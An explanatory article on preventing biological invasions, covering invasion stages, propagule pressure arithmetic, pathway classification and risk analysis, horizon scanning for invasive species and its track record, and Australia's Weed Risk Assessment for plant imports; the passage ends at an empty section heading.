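# Preventing Biological Invasions: Pathway Management, Border Inspection and Ballast Water Rules

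## How species reach new places and how the routes are classified

A biological invasion begins when people carry a living thing to a place it was very unlikely to reach alone. Sometimes they do this on purpose, as with garden plants, farmed fish and pets. Often they do it without noticing, as when beetles travel inside packing crates, ants in soil, and larvae in the ballast water that ships take on for stability. An alien species is one that people have moved outside its natural range, on purpose or by accident. Many alien species die out soon after arriving, and others survive without doing much damage. An invasive species is an alien species that spreads and causes harm, for instance by killing trees or crowding out native wildlife.

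A government trying to keep invasive species out can ban the ones it fears. It can also manage pathways, the routes and human activities that move species, such as shipping or the pet trade. The physical carrier within a pathway, such as a ballast tank or a wooden pallet, is called a vector. The main reason for managing pathways is that trade moves so many species at once that a list of banned species can never be complete.

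### The four stages of an invasion

For a long time, botanists mostly described invasions by the barriers a plant has to get past, and zoologists by the stages an animal population goes through. *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions*, published by Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues in 2011, merged the two into one sequence of four stages with barriers along the way. IPBES, the intergovernmental science panel on biodiversity, uses the same stages and barriers in its glossary entry for *invasion stages*.

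Transport takes an organism across a geographic barrier such as an ocean. Introduction puts it into the open environment. A caged parrot or a house plant may have been transported but not introduced, because it is still held in captivity or cultivation. An insect in a crate of fruit doesn't face that barrier. Establishment requires the newcomers to survive and reproduce over generations until the population sustains itself without further arrivals. During spread, the population disperses and establishes repeatedly in new places, where conditions become less like those at the original site the further it gets.

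Prevention acts on transport and introduction. Once a population is in the wild, the next option is eradication, the removal of every individual, which is realistic mainly while the population is small. The later options are containment, which keeps the species within the area it already occupies, and then mitigation, the long-term work of limiting its numbers or damage. An invasion fails if any one barrier stops it, which favours prevention, but that barrier has to hold against every introduction. Blackburn and colleagues cite starlings in New York and pines in the South African fynbos, a kind of shrubland, as species that succeeded after an earlier introduction had failed.

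The framework leaves out harm because harm does not follow the stages neatly. For example, a single fox that reached Garden Island in Western Australia had an impact without founding a population. The framework uses "invasive" for any alien species that spreads, while the Convention on Biological Diversity (the UN treaty on conserving nature) and US federal law use the word only for species that do damage. Policy generally follows the narrower meaning.

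### Propagule pressure

A propagule is any organism, or part of one, that can grow into an adult, such as a seed, spore, egg or larva. Propagule pressure is how many individuals of a species arrive, and how often. It is among the most consistent predictors of whether an alien species establishes. Border policy can change propagule pressure, but it can hardly change the climate or the species' biology.

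Leung, Drake and Lodge (2004), in *Predicting invasions*, built a method for estimating the chance of establishment from it, and the National Academies' *Relationship between Propagule Pressure and Establishment Risk*, a chapter of a 2011 US report on ballast water, sets out the arithmetic. Suppose each arriving individual has a small chance p of founding a lasting population. Its chance of failing is 1 − p. If N individuals arrive and each one's fate is independent of the others', the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

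1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.001, one chance in a thousand per individual, the formula gives:

| Individuals arriving (N) | Chance of establishment |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

Cutting arrivals from 1,000 to 100 lowers the chance of establishment from about 63% to about 10%. On a busier route, the same 90% cut, from 10,000 to 1,000, lowers it only from near certainty to about 63%. An agency that judged itself by the number of insects it stopped would prefer the busier route, where it would stop 9,000 instead of 900, even though this would reduce the chance of establishment by less.

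By the same formula, a small but steady flow of arrivals eventually makes establishment likely. If 100 individuals arrive every year, the chance of establishment is about 10% in any one year but 63% over ten years, when 1,000 have arrived.

All of this assumes that each individual's chance of establishing is independent of the others, but real organisms violate that assumption in both directions. At low numbers, individuals may fail to find mates, so each one's chance rises with the number of arrivals, which ecologists call an Allee effect. To allow for this, the National Academies' chapter rewrites the formula as an exponential and raises N to a power c greater than 1, which makes the curve S-shaped. If c is 2 and the other parameter is set so that 1,000 arrivals still give a 63% chance, 100 arrivals give about 1% instead of 10%. A deep cut in arrivals therefore reduces the risk much more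 if a species behaves this way. The evidence that species do is patchy. The chapter describes one laboratory-based model of a water flea in which adding predators produced the S shape, but also notes that Allee effects have been hard to document.

Crowding has the opposite effect. *Factors affecting establishment and population growth of the invasive weed Ambrosia artemisiifolia*, an experiment with common ragweed, uses a version of the formula in which each seed's chance of establishing falls as more seeds land together. A single event, such as a cold night, can also kill a whole consignment. Where conditions vary like this, many small arrivals pose a greater risk than one large arrival of the same total size.

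*Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) pooled 56 studies of plants, invertebrates and vertebrates and found that larger founding groups were more likely to establish in every subset tested. In 11 experimental studies for which raw outcomes were available, a tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11 (95% interval 7 to 18.5). The simple formula gives slightly more than a tenfold rise in the odds when numbers are low, so it fits these results fairly well.

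They also found that success rose most steeply between about 10 and 100 founders, and they conclude that managers need to cut releases to fewer than 10 individuals before establishment becomes unlikely. That corresponds to a p far higher than 0.001. Experimenters tend to give their animals and plants suitable habitat, and according to the National Academies' chapter, the odds should be much lower in the wild, where arrivals disperse and lose touch with one another. However, Cassey and colleagues note that bird introductions around the world show a similar critical range.

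A pathway carries many species, and each has its own curve relating the number of arrivals to the chance of establishment. Halving the arrivals of a beetle that comes by the thousand does almost nothing, because that species is on the flat top of its curve, while a rare one is still on the slope. Brockerhoff, Kimberley and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting how altering propagule pressure changes establishment rates of biological invaders*, studied the effect across many species. They used 13,828 border records of 444 species of bark beetle and longhorned beetle, found in the United States and New Zealand between 1949 and 2008, as a stand-in for how often each species arrives, and compared them with the species that had established. The relationship was so nonlinear that treatments would have to be highly effective to cut future invasions substantially, especially if trade keeps growing. Border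 records are an imperfect stand-in, since they depend on where inspectors look. But the conclusion agrees with simple arithmetic, because if the number of shipments doubles, a treatment that removes half the pests from each one leaves as many arriving as before.

### Six categories of pathway

In 2008 the ecologist Philip Hulme and colleagues sorted pathways into six categories, and the main later schemes build on theirs. Most of the examples in the table come from *Primary and secondary invasion pathways*, by Canavan, Avery and colleagues. The bird releases and the Suez Canal come from *Crossing Frontiers in Tackling Pathways of Biological Invasions*, by Essl, Bacher and colleagues. The last column gives the number of sub-categories that the Convention on Biological Diversity later added.

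| Category | How the species arrives | Example | Sub-categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | People set it free on purpose | Foreign birds that acclimatisation societies let loose from the 1860s | 8 |
| Escape | People import it to keep, and it gets out | Carp that came to the United States in the 1970s for fish farming and weed control | 12 |
| Contaminant | It travels in or on traded goods | Fire ants that reached the United States from South America in the soil of farm shipments | 10 |
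| Stowaway | It rides with the ship, container, luggage or packaging | Zebra mussels that crossed from Europe to the Great Lakes in ballast water | 11 |
| Corridor | It moves by itself through a link that people built | Red Sea species that entered the Mediterranean through the Suez Canal | 2 |
| Unaided | It spreads by itself from a neighbouring region where it is already alien | Pieces of Japanese knotweed that a flood carries downriver into the next country | 1 |

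The pathways in the table differ in who could prevent the arrival. A release requires someone's decision, so a permit system can regulate it. Preventing an escape is up to whoever keeps the animal or plant, while exporters are responsible for contaminants and carriers for stowaways. For corridors, the decision lay with whoever dug the canal. When a species arrives unaided, the receiving country can do little except help its neighbour deal with the species.

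The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Pathways of introduction of invasive alien species, their prioritization and management* splits the six main pathway categories into 44 sub-categories, such as horticulture, seed contaminant, ship ballast water and tunnels. The scheme was meant to provide a single vocabulary for all plants, animals and habitats so that countries could compare their records. Under this scheme, the same beetle can be classified differently depending on the wood it travels in. It is a contaminant inside a plank, because timber is a traded good, but a stowaway inside a pallet, because wood packaging is grouped with the means of transport.

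In *Classifying the introduction pathways of alien species*, Faulkner, Hulme and colleagues (2020) set out five properties that a pathway classification should have. Its level of detail should match the available data. Its categories should point to something a manager can do, work for any kind of organism or region, be equally detailed, and be distinct enough for an assessor to tell apart. The team found that the six main categories, which Hulme devised, have all five properties, but that the 44 sub-categories have few of them.

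The scheme can be hard to apply in practice. Essl and colleagues report that when assessors tried to fit existing databases to it, 99% of the entries in a global database of invasive species matched directly, but only 79% did in the main European inventory and 81% in the British one. Some older terms spanned several of the new ones. The categories "contaminant on plants", "contaminant nursery material" and "transportation of habitat material" overlap so much that the official guidance includes rules for which takes precedence. Often nobody knows how a species arrived. A foreign shrimp in a canal may have come on a hull, in a ballast tank or under its own power, and an assessor commonly picks the most likely route based on what is known of the animal's ecology.

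Essl and colleagues want databases to state how uncertain each pathway assignment is. In *A multiregional assessment of transnational pathways of introduction*, McGrannachan, Pagad and McGeoch (2021) classified the pathways of 18,746 dated introductions of 4,832 alien species to 101 countries. Escape was the largest category, with 38%, and horticulture alone made up 19%. Contaminants accounted for 11%, stowaways for 8%, releases for 6%, corridors for 4% and unaided spread for under 1%. The pathway was unknown for 32% of introductions and the sub-category for 38%, so more than a thousand introductions could be assigned only to one of the six broad categories.

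McGrannachan and colleagues count 56% of introductions as unintentional, but their figures add up only if all 6,035 introductions of unknown pathway are included in that group. Without them, 64% of introductions were intentional. Counting the unknowns as unintentional may well be roughly right, since accidental arrivals are the ones that go undocumented, but it is an assumption, and it determines which kind appears more common. The dataset also leaves out most known introductions, some 98,000 in all, many of which lack a date or a pathway.

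Canavan and colleagues raise a different objection, that the scheme does not separate a species' entry into a country from its movement once inside. The distinction can matter a good deal because border agencies watch for entry, while often no agency is clearly responsible for movement inside the country. When balls of green algae from Ukraine, sold for aquariums, were found to carry zebra mussels, pet shops across the United States already had them in stock. One import had created hundreds of possible starting points for an invasion before any population had established. What counts as entry depends on which border is used, since a beetle that moves from France to Germany enters a new country but was already in the European Union. In 2024, Faulkner and others published an expanded scheme that adds the ways species disperse after arrival, so it can be used for both entry and later movement.

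Researchers have also disputed whether the last two categories belong in the classification. Gilroy and colleagues proposed in 2016 that species arriving through corridors or unaided should count as native because they moved by themselves. Hulme, Bacher and colleagues (2017) called this unworkable and unwise in *Blurring alien introduction pathways risks losing the focus on invasive species policy*. Their objection is persuasive, because under the proposal a pest could reach one country in a shipping container, fly over the border, and count as native in the neighbouring country.

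### Working out which pathway is riskier

Countries that have promised to halve the rate of introductions by 2030 need a pathway risk analysis as well as a classification, because classifying pathways does not show where effort will do the most good. Essl and colleagues list ten quantities that a full analysis would require. They include how strongly a species is associated with the goods at the point of export, how much arrives and how often, whether the organism survives or breeds on the way, how easy it is to detect, how well treatment and inspection work, whether the climate and season suit it, and how likely it is to get from the goods into a suitable habitat.

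A simplified analysis of a route multiplies the volume moved in a year by the contamination rate, which is the share of items that carry a live pest, and by the share of pests that survive the journey. This gives N, the number of individuals that arrive alive. The analyst then chooses p, the chance that a single individual founds a population, taking into account the final destination of the goods. The establishment formula turns N and p into a probability, and multiplying that by the cost of an invasion gives the expected harm from a year of trade.

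Here are two invented pathways, with one pest to each contaminated item:

| Step | Cut flowers | Potted garden trees |
|---|---|---|
| Items imported per year | 10,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Contamination rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Survival in transit | 50% | 80% |
| Live pests arriving (N) | 5,000 | 400 |
| Chance per individual (p) | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Chance of establishment in a year | 4.9% | 33% |
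| Harm if a pest establishes | $20 million | $100 million |
| Expected harm from a year's trade | about $1 million | about $33 million |

The flowers bring in over twelve times as many live insects, but the expected harm from the trees is about thirty times greater. Insects on the trees are more likely to establish because they arrive on their food plant, which is then planted outdoors, while cut flowers are kept in a vase and thrown away. Tree pests also do expensive damage. A treatment that killed 90% of the pests on the trees would reduce N to 40, the chance of establishment to about 4% and the expected harm to about $4 million. It would therefore be worth up to $29 million a year, while eliminating the flower trade would save only $1 million.

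The least reliable number is p. Volumes come from customs data and contamination rates from sampling, but Essl and colleagues warn that the full set of quantities is known for very few species, and only on quite specific pathways. The trees still rank above the flowers if p for the trees is ten times too high, which lowers their expected harm to about $4 million, or if p for the flowers is ten times too low, which raises theirs to about $8 million. The ranking reverses only if both errors occur together. Many analysts instead use proxies such as the tonnage of nursery stock, which would have been misleading here because the pathway with the larger volume has the lower expected harm.

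Such models are also hard to check against history. According to the National Academies' chapter, records of established species in ports have built up over a century or so, while counts of organisms in ballast tanks come from a few ships over months or years. Fitting one to the other reveals little about the true shape of the relationship between them.

Analysing a route can account for many species at once, including unnamed ones that cannot be screened individually. The volume of trade, the length of the journey and the destination of the goods are the same for every organism on board, and a sufficiently hot oven kills anything living inside a wooden crate. McGrannachan and colleagues recommend the pathway approach where data on individual species are missing. *Invasion pathways at a crossroad* (2015) calls for better tools to assess species with no history of invasion anywhere, for which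 screening based on past behaviour has the least evidence. The pathway approach is less precise, however, because a low average contamination rate can hide the one species in five hundred that will do nearly all the damage.

Two international agreements shape what a government may do with the result. Under the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) of 1951, countries set standards for plant health, including how to carry out a pest risk analysis. Such an analysis may start from a pathway or from a named pest. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement), in force since 1995, covers import restrictions that protect human, animal or plant health. Members must base these restrictions on a risk assessment and may not restrict trade more than their chosen level of protection requires. If the scientific evidence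 is insufficient, they may restrict imports provisionally but must keep looking for the missing evidence.

A restriction can be as narrow as a ban on one kind of plant from one country. When the citrus longhorned beetle kept turning up in maples from China, the European Union banned those maples for several years and required exporters to keep the beetle out of their plants.

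## Identifying threatening species before they arrive

Pathway analysis can miss a single destructive species, so governments also commission lists of species that are still absent but seem likely to arrive and do harm. Invasion biologists call this horizon scanning. Hulme (2024), in *Trouble on the horizon*, objects to the name because in other fields it means looking for barely visible trends a decade or two ahead, whereas these scans mostly rank known invaders. A scan can cover any absent species, while the scored questionnaires that agencies use cover only proposed imports.

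### How experts draw up a list

In 2013, British researchers set out to list the alien plants and animals most likely to arrive in Great Britain, establish and harm native wildlife within ten years (Roy, Peyton and colleagues, 2014, *Horizon scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity*). They excluded microorganisms and plants already growing in British gardens, and did not consider damage to health or the economy. Many later scans, from Ghana to the Antarctic Peninsula, follow their method.

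Twenty-eight specialists worked in five groups: plants, vertebrates, marine species, freshwater invertebrates and land invertebrates. Over three months they searched the literature and earlier lists, and considered 591 species. Each species received separate scores for arrival, establishment and impact, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The product of the three scores can be as high as 125. Only the 245 species that scored at least 3 on all three went forward.

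The groups then met for two days in April 2013. Their leaders had to justify the scores to specialists in other fields, partly so that a 4 for a fish would mean the same as a 4 for a plant. Participants changed scores, added species they had overlooked and removed any that had recently established. They had planned to rank every species but soon agreed that this was impossible. They chose one species for first place, put 29 more into bands (2–10, 11–20 and 21–30) and left another 63 unranked as medium risks, for a total of 93. They voted when discussion did not produce agreement.

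First place went unanimously to the quagga mussel, a freshwater species from eastern Europe that had scored 5 on everything. It filters so much plankton out of a lake that toxic algae can take over, and it grows on native mussels. It was already well established in the Netherlands, which has a climate like England's, and it travels easily in ballast water and on boats towed overland.

For the other species, the scores were only a starting point. A Pacific seaweed called rough agar weed scored 100 but ended up in the 21–30 band, below the Argentine ant with 75. Through discussion, a panel can consider evidence that the three numbers leave out, but a different panel might rank species with the same scores differently. The minimum of 3 removes species that are unlikely to arrive, however destructive they would be. The oriental chestnut gall wasp reached the top 30 with 3 × 5 × 3 = 45, whereas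 a species with 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 would have dropped out at the first stage.

### Later scans in Europe and Britain

Roy, Bacher and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a list of invasive alien species likely to threaten biodiversity*, extended the method to the European Union. They added a fourth score, for spread, which raised the maximum to 625, and had experts score species independently before comparing results. From 329 candidates they chose 66 that were absent from the EU, and rated 8 as very high risk, 40 as high and 18 as medium. The top eight included the northern snakehead, a predatory fish, and the fox squirrel. This panel also departed from the scores, ranking two plants with the full 625 points below the black striped mussel, which had 216.

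The EU's next scan, the European Commission's *Invasive Alien Species Horizon Scanning in support of implementation of Regulation 1143/2014* (2025), began with a far larger pool of 8,857 species, drawn from earlier scans and databases. Removing native species, widespread species, species already covered by other EU rules and doubtful names left 5,076. Comparing climates, for land species only, helped reduce the list to 4,053. Specialists then picked 667 of these, and at least two experts scored each one independently. A workshop in Brussels in November 2024 cut the 667 to 165 priorities, of which 57 posed the greatest threat.

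Britain repeated its own exercise in March 2025. *Horizon-scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity* (Roy, Rorke and colleagues, 2025) lists 145 species in three bands. This time the experts also collected scores for harm to health and the economy.

### How good the forecasts have been

The quagga mussel turned up in Britain in October 2014, five months after the first British list appeared in print. One correct prediction is weak evidence that such lists work. If each of about 90 listed species had only a 5% chance of arriving within ten years, the chance that at least one would arrive would still be about 99%. The experts had ranked the quagga mussel first, which is more impressive, but it was already thriving across the North Sea. A fair test has to count the listed species that never came (false alarms) and the harmful arrivals that nobody listed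 (misses).

Peyton, Rorke and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on the 2013 list in *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach*. They counted 92 species on the list instead of 93, and looked for records of each one up to the end of 2022. They treated an animal as having arrived if anyone had recorded it in the wild, but a plant only if it had established.

| Place on the 2013 list | Species listed | Arrived by end of 2022 | Share |
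|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 11–20 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 21–30 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 31–92 | 62 | 15 | 24% |
| Whole list | 92 | 31 | 34% |

The experts did very well with their top ten, but their lower rankings were much less useful for predicting which species would arrive. The other 61 species have not arrived so far, although some still may, and controls may have kept others out.

Over the same period, 112 alien species not on the list also arrived. The experts had tried to list only harmful species, so most of these were not misses. In a quick review, Peyton and colleagues judged that 24 of the 112 may harm wildlife and that the effects of another 22 are uncertain. If all 31 listed arrivals count as harmful, the experts had named 31 of 55 harmful arrivals, or 56%. If the 22 uncertain species also count as harmful, the figure falls to 40%.

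The experts seem to have done better than chance at picking species that would arrive, unless people simply looked harder for the species on the list. Of the listed species, 34% arrived. The experts also considered 499 species that they left off, and the study doesn't say how many of the 112 unlisted arrivals came from that group. Even if all of them did, only 22% of the rejected species arrived.

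The much simpler method of checking whether a species had been seen in Britain before might have predicted arrivals about as well as the experts' scores did. The experts gave 46 of the 92 species the top score for arrival, and 22 of those (48%) arrived, against 9 of the other 46 (20%). In a statistical model that Peyton and colleagues fitted to the results, the chance of arrival was 52% for species that had been seen in Britain before the scan and 23% for the rest. This comparison covers only species that the experts had already chosen for their list, and the model may do worse on new arrivals than on those used to build it.

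Of the 31 arrivals, 19 were species that had been recorded in Britain before. Some of these were easy to forecast. People in Britain keep raccoons as pets, for instance, and the animals occasionally escape.

The experts also forecast establishment and harm, but the results for establishment are much weaker than those for arrival. Only 9 of the 92 species have established. Another three or four (the paper gives both figures) arrived and were eradicated. None of the ten vertebrates that arrived has established. They include a skunk, a coati, a snapping turtle and a lionfish whose arrival is based on a sighting without a specimen. The study did not test the forecasts of harm.

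Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins*, criticise using detections to measure a horizon scan's success. Listing a species can make people search for it, which produces more detections, and a detection doesn't show that anyone prevented damage. They would rather compare outcomes with and without a scan, such as how quickly agencies respond or how many species establish. This is hard because few long-term monitoring programmes exist.

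There is even less evidence from other countries. Peyton and colleagues mention at least four species on lists for Cyprus that later arrived, and two each from an Irish and an Italian list. They don't compare these with the full lists or count the harmful species that the lists left out, so these examples have the same weakness as the quagga mussel example.

### Where the method is weak

Experts struggle to list species that have never caused trouble anywhere. According to Peyton and colleagues, 25% of invasive species had no earlier history of invasion. Using a different measure, Hulme reports that over half of all alien species recorded since 1950 had no earlier record of establishing outside their natural range. By either measure, a large group of future invaders is very hard to detect in a scan. The European Commission study found that panels often remove species because they lack an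 invasion history. It also took much of its own starting list from previous scans, so species that earlier panels had overlooked were less likely to be included. The British panel of 2025 noted that the blood cockle had arrived without appearing on any of its previous lists, and called for a review of such omissions.

Some groups of animals also have too few specialists. In 2013 the British panel considered 335 vertebrates but only 43 land invertebrates, although there are far more insect species than vertebrate species. Seven of the nine land invertebrates it listed arrived, the highest proportion of any group, compared with 2 of the 18 freshwater invertebrates. The proportion may be high partly because the list was so short. The panel included only species with good evidence of harm to wildlife, and all six land invertebrates in the top 30 were already known as forestry pests or nuisances.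 It listed no parasitoids, insects whose young feed on and kill other insects, because it had too little information to judge them.

Readers can't tell from the published results whether all the experts feared a species or only narrowly voted to include it. In the first British scan, Roy and colleagues dealt with uncertainty through discussion rather than scoring it. The first European panel recorded its confidence in each score, but Roy and colleagues left those ratings out of the published results.

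The arithmetic also distorts the results, because a score of 5 ("very likely") does not mean five times as likely as a score of 1 ("very unlikely"). Hulme points out that scans do not use a common scale and that adding scores instead of multiplying them can change the ranking. For example, a species with scores of 5, 5 and 1 ranks above one with 3, 3 and 4 when the scores are added (11 to 10) but below it when they are multiplied (25 to 36). Hulme recommends plotting likelihood against consequences, so that decision-makers can see whether a species ranks highly because it will probably arrive or because it would do great damage.

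Automated searches have not filled the gaps so far. Hulme reviews several systems that scan news, journals and websites for early signs of a new pest or disease. Two of them, the Australian Biosecurity Intelligence Network and the International Biosecurity Intelligence System, became obsolete because they cost a lot and found little. The European Food Safety Authority has run another since 2017, which follows more than 1,000 plant pests in 72 languages. It did not report that the red imported fire ant had established in Europe until 2023, after the public media had carried the news. These systems were designed before current AI models existed, so their record is weak evidence of what newer tools could do. Prediction markets, in which people bet on whether an event will happen by a given date, have forecast outbreaks of human disease better than other methods. As of 2024, Hulme knew of no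 attempt to use them for invasive species.

### What a ranking changes

The best example of a list leading to action is the yellow-legged hornet, an Asian predator of honeybees that the British panel put in its top ten in 2013. Officials set up an alert system for the public to report sightings, and sent teams to destroy nests. The hornet first appeared in Britain in 2016. By the end of 2023 there had been 118 records of it and 109 nests had been destroyed, and Peyton and colleagues report that it had not established. The scan probably wasn't the only reason Britain was prepared, because the hornet had been spreading in France since 2004 and the secretariat that coordinates British policy on alien species was drawing up contingency plans in response. The quagga mussel, which the panel ranked higher than the hornet, has established in Britain.

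A ranking can also lead to legal restrictions. Nine of the 92 species are now on Britain's list of Species of Special Concern, which makes it illegal to import, keep, breed, sell or release them, although six of the nine have still arrived. In the EU, a species identified by a scan needs a full risk assessment before it can join the Union list of species restricted across the EU.

Restrictions then affect a species' score in later scans. In 2019 the British panel gave the American bullfrog a score of 5 for arrival. After the EU banned its sale and closed off the pet trade as a route, the 2025 panel lowered the score to 4, and the bullfrog is no longer in the top 20.

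Often the warning comes too late or nobody acts on it. The first European scan rated the red imported fire ant a high risk. The scan's final report, *Invasive Alien Species*, came out in 2015, but the results did not reach a journal until December 2018, more than three years later. By then, according to Hulme, the ant was already established in Sicily. Hulme finds little evidence that decision-makers follow up on academic lists, which tend to recommend more risk assessment or additions to a watch list.

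Experts donate their time to scans, so governments pay mostly for travel and meals, which makes scans look cheap. Organisers of a scan of 13 UK Overseas Territories valued the donated time at almost £1 million. Haubrock and colleagues argue that scans reduce harm only if border officials and response teams are ready to use the results.

Even a well-funded agency may struggle to deal with candidate species one by one. Besides its 165 priority species, the European Commission study lists 49 genera and six families as needing additional policy measures because they contain so many potential invaders.

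## Deciding which species may be imported

A horizon scan identifies species that might arrive, but officials must also accept or refuse each species that importers ask to bring in. These decisions matter a great deal for weeds, because people introduced most of them deliberately. Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, cites a count in which 67% of the alien plants now growing wild in Australia had been introduced as ornamentals or crops.

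Governments decide which species may be imported in one of two ways. Under a prohibited list, any species may be imported unless the government has listed it. Under a permitted list, only listed species may be imported, and anyone who wants to import another must first get it listed. A plant that nobody has studied can therefore be imported under a prohibited list but not under a permitted one. A permitted list works only if officials can assess new species fairly quickly, and the best-known method for this is Australia's Weed Risk Assessment.

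### Australia's weed questionnaire

Before 1996 Australia checked proposed plants against a prohibited list of species that were weeds elsewhere or known to carry pests and diseases. A 1996 quarantine review led by Malcolm Nairn found that the list did too little to keep out new weeds and recommended a list of permitted species. According to the Department of Agriculture's *Development of the Weed Risk Assessment system*, the government endorsed the Weed Risk Assessment questionnaire in April 1997. Soon afterwards it prohibited all plant species except those on a new Permitted Seeds List.

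The list at first included 2,913 entries for whole genera, which allowed imports of every species in those genera, including species new to Australia. In December 2006 the department finished replacing these entries with the species in those genera that were already in the country.

The Department of Agriculture's *The Weed Risk Assessment process* sets out three steps. An importer looks the plant up in an online database of import conditions and, if it isn't there, submits a form. The department then checks whether the species already grows in Australia. If it doesn't, officials carry out the risk assessment. Paul Pheloung designed this assessment in the 1990s so that one person could complete it from published information in a day or less. The last step, evaluation after entry, is used only when the assessment is inconclusive.

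Assessors answer up to 49 questions. Thirteen cover history and climate, such as whether the plant is a weed elsewhere and whether Australia's climate would suit it. Twelve cover undesirable traits, such as spines, toxicity and a tendency to smother other plants. The other 24 cover the plant's biology: its type, how it reproduces, how its seeds travel and how well it persists.

For most questions the answer adds or subtracts a point, and "unknown" counts as zero. A few count for more. A record as a weed elsewhere, for example, adds more points if the climates match well. The Department of Agriculture's *Weed Risk Assessment system* gives the thresholds:

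| Total score | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Accept |
| 1 to 6 | Reject until someone evaluates the plant further |
| Above 6 | Reject |

Water hyacinth, a floating South American plant with purple flowers, shows how the scoring works. It has been in Australia since the 1890s, but testers score such plants as if they had never arrived. Here is an outline using ten of the 49 questions and assuming a good climate match:

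| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Does it grow wild outside its native range? | Yes, on several continents | 2 |
| Is it a weed of agriculture? | Yes, it blocks irrigation canals | 4 |
| Is it a weed of natural habitats? | Yes, it covers lakes and rivers | 4 |
| Does it live in water? | Yes | 5 |
| Does it form dense growth? | Yes, floating mats | 1 |
| Can it multiply from fragments? | Yes | 1 |
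| Do people spread it on purpose? | Yes, as a pond plant | 1 |
| Does water carry it? | Yes | 1 |
| Does it have spines? | No | 0 |
| Do herbicides control it? | Yes | −1 |
| **Total so far** | | **18** |

The plant scores 10 points on the first three questions, which is enough for rejection before an assessor considers how it grows. Several of the other 39 answers would also count against it, including the one about how long its seeds survive in mud.

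A species with no record elsewhere can fail only on its biology, and ordinary garden plants pick up points there easily. For example, a shrub gets one point each for setting viable seed, pollinating itself, growing from fragments, having berries that birds eat and being popular enough for gardeners to pass around. Unless other answers bring this total of 5 below 1, the shrub cannot be imported until someone evaluates it further.

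### How well the questionnaire tells weeds from harmless plants

Pheloung tested the system on 370 species already in Australia, and published the results with Peter Williams and Stephan Halloy in 1999. Scientists who knew the plants filled in the questionnaire, using only what was known from outside Australia. In a separate survey, 12 scientists classed the species they knew as serious weeds, minor weeds or non-weeds. There were 139 serious weeds, 147 minor weeds and 84 non-weeds.

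The system accepted none of the serious weeds and 16% of the minor ones. It rejected 7% of the non-weeds outright and left 29% of all species for further evaluation. An older, simpler questionnaire also stopped every serious weed, but it rejected 26% of the non-weeds.

No threshold could completely separate serious weeds from non-weeds because their scores overlapped. Rejecting plants that scored 6, as well as those that scored higher, would have reduced the undecided group from 29% to 22% of species but raised the share of non-weeds rejected from 7% to 15%.

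New Zealand adopted the system with small changes after a similar test on about 200 species. In *Weeding Out the Unwanted*, Williams describes how 11 people, including farming specialists, conservationists and botanists, rated the same plants for weediness. The system rejected 98% of the major weeds. It rejected 65% of the minor weeds, held another 27% for evaluation and accepted about 8%. It accepted 64% of the non-weeds.

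Researchers have since tried versions of the system in places as different as Florida, the Czech Republic, Tanzania and Japan's Bonin Islands. In 2008 Doria Gordon and colleagues compared the tests done by then and found that, on average, the system rejected 90% of known invasive plants and accepted 70% of known harmless ones. *The Development of a Plant Risk Evaluation (PRE) Tool* (Conser, Seebacher and colleagues, 2015) reports accuracy of 90–100% for invasive plants but anywhere from 21% to 75% for harmless ones.

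Some harmless plants that the system fails to accept are only awaiting evaluation. Gordon (2008) reported in *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment* that a short second round of screening cut the undecided group from 27% of species to 10%. Importers still cannot bring in an undecided plant until someone finds more information about it.

These results are probably too good. Lonsdale, an Australian ecologist, compares weed screening with medical testing and lists several ways in which the trials fall short. Researchers have often tested a system on the same species they used to design it, as Pheloung did when he chose his thresholds using the 370 test species. Doctors evaluate diagnostic tests "blind", but the people scoring a plant often know that it is a notorious weed. Some trials also drop poorly known species, which are the hardest to judge at a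 border.

Lonsdale also points out that assessors in a trial can describe how a plant behaves where it has already invaded. At a real border they would often know only how it behaves in its native range, where insects and diseases keep it in check. A plant that counts as harmless today may also become a weed later, sometimes centuries after its introduction.

*Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system*, which reports a test in Florida, notes that trials in different regions also differed in the share of weeds among the test plants and in the evidence assessors required before answering a question. In the Florida data, such choices had fairly little effect on overall accuracy.

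Weber, Panetta and colleagues (2009), in *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation*, reviewed how the Australian system had classified species since 1997. Such a review can show which plants officials refuse, but not how many of them would have been harmless, because nobody plants them.

Several groups have tried to improve screening. Conser and colleagues built a tool for American garden plants by taking 56 questions from earlier systems and keeping or merging those that worked, which left 19. In a test on 92 further species, the tool rejected 52 of 56 invasive plants (93%) and left the other four undecided. It accepted 97% of the 36 harmless plants and rejected none. They also report that a US Department of Agriculture tool correctly classified 94% of major invaders and 97% of harmless plants.

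The garden-plant test was fairly easy, however. The harmless species came from lists of plants recommended to Californian gardeners, and nearly all the invasive ones came from an inventory of the state's known invaders, so there were few borderline cases. The team excluded evidence from California, but 6 of the 23 available points still depend on whether the plant has spread or become invasive elsewhere.

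A newer tool from New Zealand relies even more on a plant's history. It combines climate suitability, the number of scientific papers about the plant as a weed, and its global distribution. The Bioeconomy Science Institute (2025), which developed the tool, reports 88% accuracy against experts' classifications in tests for New Zealand and California, and has run it on more than 20,000 plant species. The institute says a conventional assessment takes up to 24 hours per species, so assessing that many conventionally could take about 240 working years.

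Matching expert judgment is a weaker test of the tool than predicting how a plant will behave. Its results are also least certain for low-ranking species with little data, including plants that no one has yet grown abroad. The institute recommends using it for initial screening before a full assessment.

### What happens when few of the plants are weeds

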